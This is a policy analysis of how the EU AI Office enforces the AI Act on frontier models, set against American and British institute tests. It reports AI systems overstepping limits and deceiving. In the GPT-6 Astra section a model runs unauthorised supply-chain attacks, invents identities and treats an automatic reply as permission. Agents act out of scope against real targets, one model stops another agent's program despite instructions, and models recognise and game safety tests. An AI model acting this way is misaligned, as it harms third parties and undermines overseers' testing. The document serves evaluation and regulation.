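As of early December 2026, the AI Office did not appear to have published its own findings on any named model, American, Chinese or European. It could have tested one without saying so, because Article 92 does not require it to publish results. Anyone who wants test results for GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek V4 has to rely on the developers, research groups such as Concordia and Fangcun, or other governments' institutes.

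The Office has so far prepared for its own evaluations by contracting out evaluation work, appointing a lead scientific adviser and taking part in joint tests with other countries' institutes. It has also held a workshop on the qualifications to expect of outside evaluators. The Joint Research Centre's studies, described earlier, could help the Office decide which tests reveal high-impact capabilities.

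The Office shares some of its analysis with the bodies that advise the Commission. Uuk reported that on 16 November it presented an overview of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents business, civil society and others. Two days later the Board also received a technological overview. The Office is therefore following the field, but the public cannot see which models it is concerned about.

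### Staff and money

About 40 people work in the unit responsible for systemic-risk models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in late July. A few days later tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico report, gave 37. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. The New York Times also reported about 40 in September.

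Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have had about 75 members by the autumn, which the September figure contradicts. They may have joined other units, or Associated Press may have mistaken the existing team for new staff.

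CNAS counted seven Chinese developers of strong open-weight models. Together with Mistral and five American developers, that makes 13 companies. If all of them had models in the class, the unit would have about three people for each company, including managers and lawyers. Those three would have to read the company's documents, follow its incidents and keep up with several new models a year. A single thorough evaluation could take them much of the year.

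The unit also started late. tportal reported that it had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who leads the Office, ran it herself. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy but not directly on AI safety. Hiring had been difficult too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025.

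Estimates of how many people the Office needs are much higher. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that its safety and compliance units should have at least 200 staff in total. Christoph reported that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 and judged the planned budget inadequate. Neither figure is neutral, since Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement and Voss was arguing for a larger Office, but even half the lower figure would be twice the number of people in the safety unit.

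Britain's latest Budget included £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to SCL, as part of a package worth more than £600 million. SCL did not say how many years the money covers. The Commission's spending on tests is harder to isolate because the AI Office also writes guidance, supports European AI companies and supervises certain AI systems. The two bodies also have different jobs. The British institute needs a developer's agreement for any access beyond what the public has, and it cannot fine anyone. The AI Office can compel access but may not have enough people to make good use of it.

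Hardware is another constraint. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 trillion bytes if each is stored in one byte. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 billion bytes, so the Office would need at least 35 of them to load the model once, and many more to run thousands of long tests in parallel. It could rent the chips, but for a closed model that would mean giving the developer's secret weights to a cloud provider, quite possibly an American one that also develops models or has invested in a competitor. Testing on the developer's own machines is safer for the weights but makes the Office more dependent on the developer.

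### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on "embedded evaluations" in January 2027. The European Commission uses the term in its *Call for participants* for independent evaluators who work with employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

The idea addresses a weakness of one-off tests. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing the records of more than 141,000 test runs. An outside team that ran a few thousand tests of its own would probably have seen nothing like them. Someone working inside the company could have read the records, talked to the engineers and perhaps noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet.

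The call includes questions about who should grade the evaluators, how long they should stay, and whether they should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally. It also covers what they may publish, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report. These publication rules matter because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to describe a serious problem would help the company more than the public.

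Hungary has proposed placing vetted EU evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The Commission can already demand employee-level access, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose, and only after consulting the Board. The Act says nothing about a permanent presence. The Commission could write one into a provider's binding commitments if the provider offered it. Otherwise it would probably need a change in the law, and American companies might refuse to admit foreign government officials to their research sites permanently. They may accept independent evaluators more readily. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, although a company can also dismiss evaluators it has invited.

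Finland and Estonia have called for an independent European capacity to test the most advanced models. The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group made a similar recommendation on 16 November in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, urging Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. Building this capacity would take years and a lot of money. It would be most useful for testing Chinese open-weight models, because DeepSeek may never agree to host European evaluators, but the EU can test V4 without its agreement.

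### Does the Office have to take companies at their word?

Critics say that the Office depends on what developers choose to tell it. The open letter from The Future Society and others to EU leaders made this point about compute figures and test results. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Other reports say instead that OpenAI told the Commission before it published anything, but in both accounts the news came from OpenAI.

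Martino Lena took the objection further, arguing that developers also decide what counts as safe and which tests are conclusive. Her example was the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. When Astra refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. This is cautious, since it risks overstating the danger. Another developer could count the same refusals as failures and report a less capable model. The Office could not compare the two results unless it knew about the difference. Lena proposed that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices and require them to explain each choice.

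The Office's best reply is Article 92, which lets it choose its own tests, run them on every company's model and count refusals the same way each time. The threat of an evaluation may also make companies more careful about what they write, even if the Office only ever tests a few models. But this depends on the Office using the power, and it had not visibly done so in the first four months. Its own tests would also involve judgements, such as how much help a model must give an attacker before the concern is "serious and substantiated". A company could dispute the Office's judgements in court, though, while outsiders can do little about judgements a company makes.

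An evaluation is least useful for checking a model's training compute, the figure that decides whether the model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class. Suppose a company reports that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, but the true figure is 2 × 10^25. No test of the finished model would reliably reveal the difference. The Office would need records of how many chips the company used and for how long. The implementing regulation mentions access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, not to the machines that trained it. Its list is open-ended, so the Commission could ask for those records too. It could also demand them in a request for information, but it would then again be relying on documents the company had prepared. An employee who knew the real figure could report it through the Commission's whistleblower tool.

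## When the Commission and the developer's home institute disagree

If the European Commission and the testing institute in a developer's home country reach different conclusions about a model, the Commission's conclusion determines what the developer has to do in the EU. The Act does not require the Commission to ask for a foreign institute's result. The developer can submit one as evidence, and the Commission has to consider it but does not have to accept it.

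### The legal weight of a foreign result

The Act's articles on classifying models, evaluating them and ordering corrective measures do not mention foreign institutes. Article 39 lets a testing body from outside the EU assess high-risk AI systems if its country has an agreement with the Union and the body meets equivalent requirements, but the chapter on general-purpose models has no such provision.

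The Commission's guidelines let a company contest its classification with benchmark results, which could include results from CAISI, the American institute. The Code of Practice often requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, and a government institute could plausibly be one. A CAISI test would then help a company show that it had looked for a risk, but the AI Office could still find that the test was too narrow.

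No publicly known agreement obliges the AI Office to accept results from CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or a Chinese body. A memorandum between officials could not create such a duty, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive competence over these models and a memorandum cannot amend the Act. A formal international agreement could create one. Under the EU's agreement with the United States on medicines, for example, European regulators rely on American inspections of American factories. A similar agreement on AI models would require both sides to agree on what an adequate test is, which the institutes are still working out.

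The Commission cannot ignore a foreign result, however, because EU courts expect it to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially and to give reasons for its decisions. If a developer submitted a CAISI report on the risk in dispute and the Commission's decision did not address it, the developer would have a good argument in court. The Commission could address the report without showing that CAISI was wrong, by explaining that CAISI had tested a different version of the model or answered a different question.

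### Disagreements over classification

The Commission and the home institute will rarely disagree about whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, because that usually depends on training compute rather than test results. Test results matter more when a company contests the presumption of systemic risk, or when the Commission wants to designate a model below the compute threshold. DeepSeek V4, which CAISI has tested, could be such a model.

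CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier. Six of the nine benchmarks show the pattern:

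| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
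| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |

V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks and trailed it badly on the last three, which DeepSeek's technical report did not include. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's set, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its set before seeing any results and keeps PortBench private, so developers could not have trained a model on those tasks.

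To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

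The method gives each field equal weight. For V4, a single benchmark represented hacking, and CAISI had to estimate part of the score from a subset of the challenges, so about a fifth of V4's overall rating seems to depend on one uncertain number. An institute that gave more weight to mathematics, where V4 was level with Opus 4.6, would have found a smaller gap from the same results.

Other estimates vary too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Mozilla had put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier in September. Epoch AI estimated that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The Tom's Hardware article suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as American developers made distillation harder and Washington restricted the renting of chips. By contrast, Anthropic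 co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AISI had found that the gap in hacking skills between open-weight and closed models shrank during the year. AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and in simulated networks. The two institutes' findings do not contradict each other, since an eight-month gap can still be shrinking.

If the Commission designated V4 because of its capabilities, DeepSeek's best defence would be an American government report that its model was eight months behind. The Commission could respond by quoting DeepSeek's own technical report, which puts V4 level with the leading models. Because the two reports conflict, the Commission would probably do better to rely on V4's reach as well.

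### Kimi K3 and the difference between capable and dangerous

In July 2026 the American and British institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that had just topped a leaderboard for frontend coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was far less impressive at hacking.

One of the institutes' two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The strongest models reached it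 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven.

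For EU classification, these results favour Moonshot because they show a model well behind the leaders in one important field. They are less reassuring about safety, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. A criminal with no special access might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The simulated network had no defenders, so one success in ten does not mean that K3 could break into a well-run company.

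The Commission and a home institute could easily agree on every number here and still disagree about how dangerous K3 is. One might emphasise that K3 is much weaker than the best models, and the other that anyone could soon download it.

Chinese evaluators have mostly studied how DeepSeek's models behave. The best-known results come from Concordia AI and Fangcun AI, neither of which is a state institute. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash behaved better than earlier V4 models in tests involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But The Straits Times reported that, in one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. CAISI's April report measured how well an earlier model solved problems, not this kind of behaviour. A Chinese group and an American institute could therefore both be right if the first found that DeepSeek's models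 are getting safer and the second found that they lag in capability.

### GPT-6 Astra: the British result and OpenAI's

In September 2026, OpenAI and the British institute published conflicting assessments of whether GPT-6 Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Before Astra was released, AISI asked it to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it attacked anything it was not supposed to. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did affected real systems. AISI switched off the classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

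In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed, local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often sent a request for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval even though it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

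OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran both models on its own coding tasks and counted the cases in which monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the security company Socket, reports 34 such cases for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. However, monitoring flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

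These results rank the two models in opposite orders, but they come from very different tests. OpenAI used its staff's coding tasks, in which attacking someone is seldom a useful step, while AISI used a hacking exercise, in which it often is. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks in its own set of realistic hacking problems, while Sol solved 14%. Sol may therefore have started some attacks that it lacked the skill to finish. That probably explains only part of the difference, because AISI also found that Astra made more unauthorised attempts of several kinds.

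Both results are limited because Astra may have recognised that AISI's environment was a simulation and behaved differently than it would in reality. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card, noting that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

Using both OpenAI's figures and the British ones, the Commission could conclude that Astra is safer than Sol for ordinary programming but riskier for security work, and require safeguards for security work. This would be more useful than concluding from OpenAI's figures alone that Astra was an improvement on Sol, or from the British figures alone that it was worse.

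There was no such disagreement about how well Astra can hack. OpenAI itself rated the model Critical under its safety framework and reported a perfect score on ExploitBench. It then built a second set of 20 newer flaws because it suspected the model might have seen the original ones in training.

This comparison leaves out OpenAI's home institute, CAISI, which does not seem to have published a finding on Astra. CAISI's best-known recent reports on individual models concern Chinese ones, including an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release but less capable than the leading American models. The American and British institutes published the results of their joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024, so CAISI could publish results for American models again. For now, the EU is more likely to encounter a CAISI finding on DeepSeek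 than one on OpenAI.

### Why the same test gives different scores

Institutes can disagree even when they run the same test on the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, brings together government testing bodies, including the EU's AI Office. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its use of several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes used the exercises mainly to compare methods, so the scores are not official judgments of the models. AISI reported that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice.

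CAISI's notes on V4 show that a score depends on many choices by the evaluator. CAISI tends to get lower results on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators, which it attributes to the instructions it gives the model, the software tools around the model and the limit on how much text the model may process. On ARC-AGI-2, it reports the average across tasks, while the benchmark's official method combines them differently. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on a science benchmark to check that it had set up the model correctly. In the joint test of K3, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which hacking tests the institutes could run, so they based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

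Chance adds to the differences, particularly in long tests that institutes can run only a few times. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack 30% of the time. An institute that made ten attempts would see at most one success in about 15% of cases, and five or more in another 15%. Two institutes using the same methods could therefore report one success in ten and five in ten for the same model. The Commission should ask for the number of attempts before treating such a gap as a real disagreement.

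A model may also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. V4 Pro's reasoning, for instance, included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. An institute with a more realistic test could therefore find more misbehaviour than one with a crude test, even if both were investigating the same question.

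### A worked example: CAISI finds no serious risk and the Commission finds one

The following case is hypothetical. An American company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, €3 billion of it from the EU, releases a new model in Europe and the United States in March 2027. The company used 10^26 operations to train it, so the model is in the systemic-risk class. CAISI tested it before release and found no serious cyber risk. That summer the AI Office consults the Board, obtains access and runs its own evaluation, in which the model takes over a simulated hospital network in six of ten attempts.

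The results differ because the test conditions differed, and each result is correct for its own test. CAISI tested the model with the filters that customers encounter and stopped each attempt after 10 million tokens. The Office removed the filters and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

The Commission invites the company to a structured dialogue. The company submits CAISI's report and argues that nobody outside the company can use the model without its filters. This argument is reasonable and the Commission has to address it, so it asks for the records of CAISI's runs and has its experts try to get past the filters. If they fail after a serious effort, the Commission could accept that the risk is under control and close the matter, despite the alarming result of its own test. In this example, the experts succeed in two days. CAISI's report no longer resolves the Commission's concern,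 because its conclusion depended on filters that turned out to be weak.

The company is then likely to offer commitments, such as repairing the filters, verifying the identity of customers who want help with security testing, and letting the Office retest the model after three months. If the Commission accepted them, it would make them binding and end the case without either authority having to withdraw its finding.

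Suppose instead that the company refuses because it thinks a clean result from its own government should be enough. On Wednesday 1 September the Commission tells the company that it intends to adopt a measure requiring the company to reduce the risk. The company has until at least 15 September to respond. The Commission then adopts the measure, explaining why it found a serious and substantiated concern despite CAISI's result. The company can challenge the measure in the EU courts, but it has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the measure.

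The company now has three choices:

| Choice | What customers notice | Advantage for the company | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | Everyone gets the stronger filters | Only one version to maintain | American customers lose functions that CAISI had not objected to |
| Change the EU version | Only customers in the EU get the stronger filters | Keeps its product unchanged elsewhere | Two versions to test, and some users will find ways around the border |
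| Leave the EU | Europeans lose the model | No further changes to make for the Commission | Loses up to €3 billion a year |

Avoiding a fine would not justify leaving the EU market, because the highest possible fine would be €600 million and the company would lose five times that much revenue every year. Leaving would make sense only if the Commission's demands badly damaged the product, or if the company expected many more of them. The company could not settle the matter by paying the fine, because it would still have to reduce the risk.

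The company would most likely change only the EU version if it could do so cheaply. For Europeans this is worse than a worldwide change, because an attacker with an American account could still use the weaker filters against a hospital in Lyon. The Commission could do little about that, since the Act regulates only the company's sales in Europe. A company that had released the model's weights would not have this choice, because copies of the unchanged version would already be in circulation.

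In this example, the company can satisfy both authorities, because CAISI found no serious risk but did not order the company to sell the model without stronger filters. A direct legal conflict would arise only if Washington barred the company from complying with the Commission, for instance by forbidding it to give the Commission access to the model. The dispute would then be between governments rather than about test results.

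### The reverse case: the home institute is alarmed

If CAISI finds a serious risk in the American model and the Commission does not, the US government may still press the company to hold the model back. The Act has no licence for general-purpose models, so a reassuring evaluation by the Commission means only that it has found no reason to intervene yet. If the company withdrew the model everywhere at the US government's request, the Commission could not require it to keep selling in Europe.

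If the company kept selling the model in Europe, CAISI's finding would still matter there. If the company left the finding out of the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, it would find it hard to show that the assessment was adequate. The scientific panel could cite the finding in a qualified alert, and the AI Office could retest the model using CAISI's methods. But the Commission would need its own evaluation before it could request that the company reduce the risk.

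The Commission can therefore open an investigation because of a foreign warning, but it needs more than the warning to complete one. It can also investigate despite a reassuring foreign result. The Commission can act on a warning only if it knows the warning exists, and CAISI might share one with the company and American security agencies without publishing it. If the AI Office suspected that such a report existed, it could send the company a request for information asking for it, but the company might answer that American secrecy rules prevented it from handing over the details.

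Something close to the reverse happened in December 2026, although the alarm came from Britain. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with proper security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had spent five months building the network and had expected it to withstand every model released in 2026.

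OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model had been on general sale for about two weeks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

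The Commission could use this result as grounds for its own evaluation of the model. It would need to test the version sold in Europe, with its safeguards in place, and find out how easily someone could get around them. The British figures do not show this, because AISI had switched the safeguards off.

### Should the Commission defer anyway?

The Commission could choose to accept home institutes' findings, though the law does not require it to. Supporters can argue that these institutes get better access to models. AISI had access to Astra before its release, while the Commission did not get to test Claude Mythos in the spring. Government institutes may also be able to draw on intelligence about how criminals and hostile states use AI, which a commercial evaluator or a civil servant in Brussels would not see.

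Expertise is another argument for deference. The AI Office has a small safety unit and would struggle to build tests as demanding as Zero Energy for every serious risk. Once a test exists, running it is cheap. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so twelve runs cost roughly $2,000. Most of the money goes to designing the network and paying specialists to interpret what the model did. If the institutes shared their test environments, the Office could save most of the cost of duplicate testing and still reach its own conclusion. However, each additional copy of a secret test makes it more likely that the test will leak and end up in a model's training data.

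Repeating a test can also be dangerous. In its July runs, AISI found that agents had taken 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, some of them directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and Sol took the other two in a single run. OpenAI reported that AISI had given the agents live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. If one of the world's most experienced institutes can make this mistake, a newer team in Brussels could too, and each duplicate test adds to the risk.

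One argument for the Commission judging models independently is that a home institute may serve its own country's interests. The US Department of Commerce, which runs CAISI, also promotes American business. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI described their security shortcomings and censorship as possible risks to US national security. Those are legitimate concerns for an American agency, but the EU Act applies a different test. The joint report on K3 compared the Chinese model's scores with an average for American models, which, according to Shen, it did not name. A European regulator could not tell from that average how dangerous any particular American model was.

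There is some evidence that the institutes are not simply biased. CAISI's first report found DeepSeek's models worse than American ones even on cost, but in April it found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. The British institute published the unflattering results on Astra although it depends on developers' goodwill for early access. But these reports do not show whether CAISI would publish a damaging result about an important American company while Washington was defending that company against Brussels. The Commission is not neutral either, since it wants European AI companies to succeed.

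Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. A company facing a fine can see the Commission's file, and EU judges must be able to follow the Commission's reasoning, so it could hardly justify closing a case on the basis of a secret American report. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality arrangements, but CAISI tests models and does not regulate them, so it may not qualify. The AI Office is already considering a similar difficulty with private evaluators. In its call for the January workshop, the Commission asked how to take account of evaluators' confidential work when judging their experience, and how reports should indicate that a redaction affects their conclusions. The criteria in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Commission's report on an earlier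 workshop, would be a sensible starting point for judging a foreign institute's work.

Accountability is the strongest reason for the Commission to keep the decision. Members of the European Parliament can question Virkkunen about a model that the Commission left on the market, and providers can challenge its decisions in court. Europeans have no comparable way to challenge CAISI. If the Commission adopted CAISI's conclusion, it would also leave some of the risks in the Act unexamined. CAISI's evaluation of V4 covered five fields of ability, while the EU's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and effects on society at large.

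The Commission seems to be building its own capacity to test models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was setting up secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on providers' information, and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The AI Office has also hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests for cyber risks and carry out assessments on demand. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the other members are the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory.

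While that capacity is small, it makes sense for the Office to use foreign institutes' data without adopting their conclusions. It could ask for a test's settings and full records, then repeat part of the test. Suppose CAISI reported no successful attacks in 50 attempts, and the Office then succeeded in three out of ten. The true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, but even at that rate the Office would see three or more successes in ten attempts only about 2% of the time. Its result would therefore strongly suggest that the two teams had not tested the same thing, and the Office could look for the difference before accusing anyone of missing a risk.

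## ByteDance v Commission: contesting an EU designation in court

A company that disputes the Commission's findings about its model can challenge the decision in court. By early December 2026 no EU court was known to have ruled on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and there was no publicly known designation to challenge. The closest precedent is a case under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law on the largest online platforms. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a "gatekeeper" under that law. ByteDance sued, lost in July 2024 and appealed.

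### Why the case is close

A gatekeeper has to follow rules meant to keep digital markets open to competitors and fair to the businesses that depend on big platforms. The DMA's three requirements for designating a gatekeeper are vague, so the law sets numerical thresholds for them and presumes that a company that reaches the thresholds meets the requirements.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption | TikTok |
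|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states | Turnover too low, but ByteDance's value was above €75 billion and TikTok was available in every member state |
| An important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | 125 million end users in 2022, and more than 10,000 business users |
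| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years | Reached in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

The AI Act works in much the same way, with "high-impact capabilities" as the vague requirement and 10^25 operations as the numerical threshold. Under both laws, the company must prove that it is an exception.

A gatekeeper, however, always receives a Commission decision, while a model above the compute threshold enters the systemic-risk class automatically. EU courts annul decisions, and a developer that only notified the Commission would probably have none to challenge. The developer would first have to claim an exception, and the Commission would have to reject it.

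### ByteDance's arguments

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission sent its preliminary views three weeks later and designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September. The General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed ByteDance's action on 17 July 2024. ByteDance did not dispute that it had reached the thresholds, so the case was about whether its arguments for an exception were good enough.

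ByteDance argued that it had little impact on the European market because its EU turnover was low and its market value came mostly from China. The court answered that turnover and market value are alternative thresholds, so missing one does not by itself defeat a presumption based on the other. It also said that the source of the value did not matter, because ByteDance could use money made in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe.

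ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because its users were not tied to it. About 82% of them also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook. But ByteDance's own data showed that more than 65% of the users of each network it had listed also used two others. If such overlap were a defence, almost no social network could be a gatekeeper. The figures also left out how much time people spent on each network, and the Commission had found that TikTok's users, especially young ones, spent more time there than elsewhere.

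TikTok's smaller size did not help ByteDance either, since TikTok was already about half as large as Facebook or Instagram and growing. ByteDance pointed out that Microsoft had fared better with its arguments about its Bing search engine and Edge browser. But Microsoft had given the Commission figures showing that Bing had 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge was ten times smaller than Chrome. The Commission investigated both services further and eventually decided not to designate them.

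Finally, ByteDance called itself a challenger and noted that Meta and Google had copied TikTok's short videos and grown quickly. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but held that a challenger can become a gatekeeper, as TikTok had. Competition among a few large companies does not show that a smaller one could enter the market.

The Commission wrongly dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover and evidence about advertising on TikTok as irrelevant. It also stated in the final decision that ByteDance had its own "ecosystem" of connected services, without first giving the company a chance to respond. None of these mistakes led to annulment, because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient. On the ecosystem claim, ByteDance needed to show only that the outcome might have been different if it had been heard, but it failed because the other reasons already assumed that it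 had no ecosystem.

### The standard of proof

The DMA requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. ByteDance argued that doubts or evidence that looked persuasive at first sight should be enough for the Commission to investigate further. The General Court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, but that the Commission may not demand proof that conclusively rebuts the presumption.

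Evidence does not have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to one of the presumptions. The Commission could therefore disregard ByteDance's more general complaints, such as its claim that designation would burden a newcomer with compliance costs and defeat the purpose of the law.

The company also has to present its evidence to the Commission in time. ByteDance gave the court new figures showing that TikTok had only a small share of all users across nine platforms. The judges refused to consider them because ByteDance had not submitted them to the Commission. They would have considered new evidence only on points in the decision that ByteDance had been unable to comment on beforehand.

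### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 26 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Such appeals can concern only points of law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, press release on the judgment, 2024), so this one cannot reopen the question of how large TikTok is.

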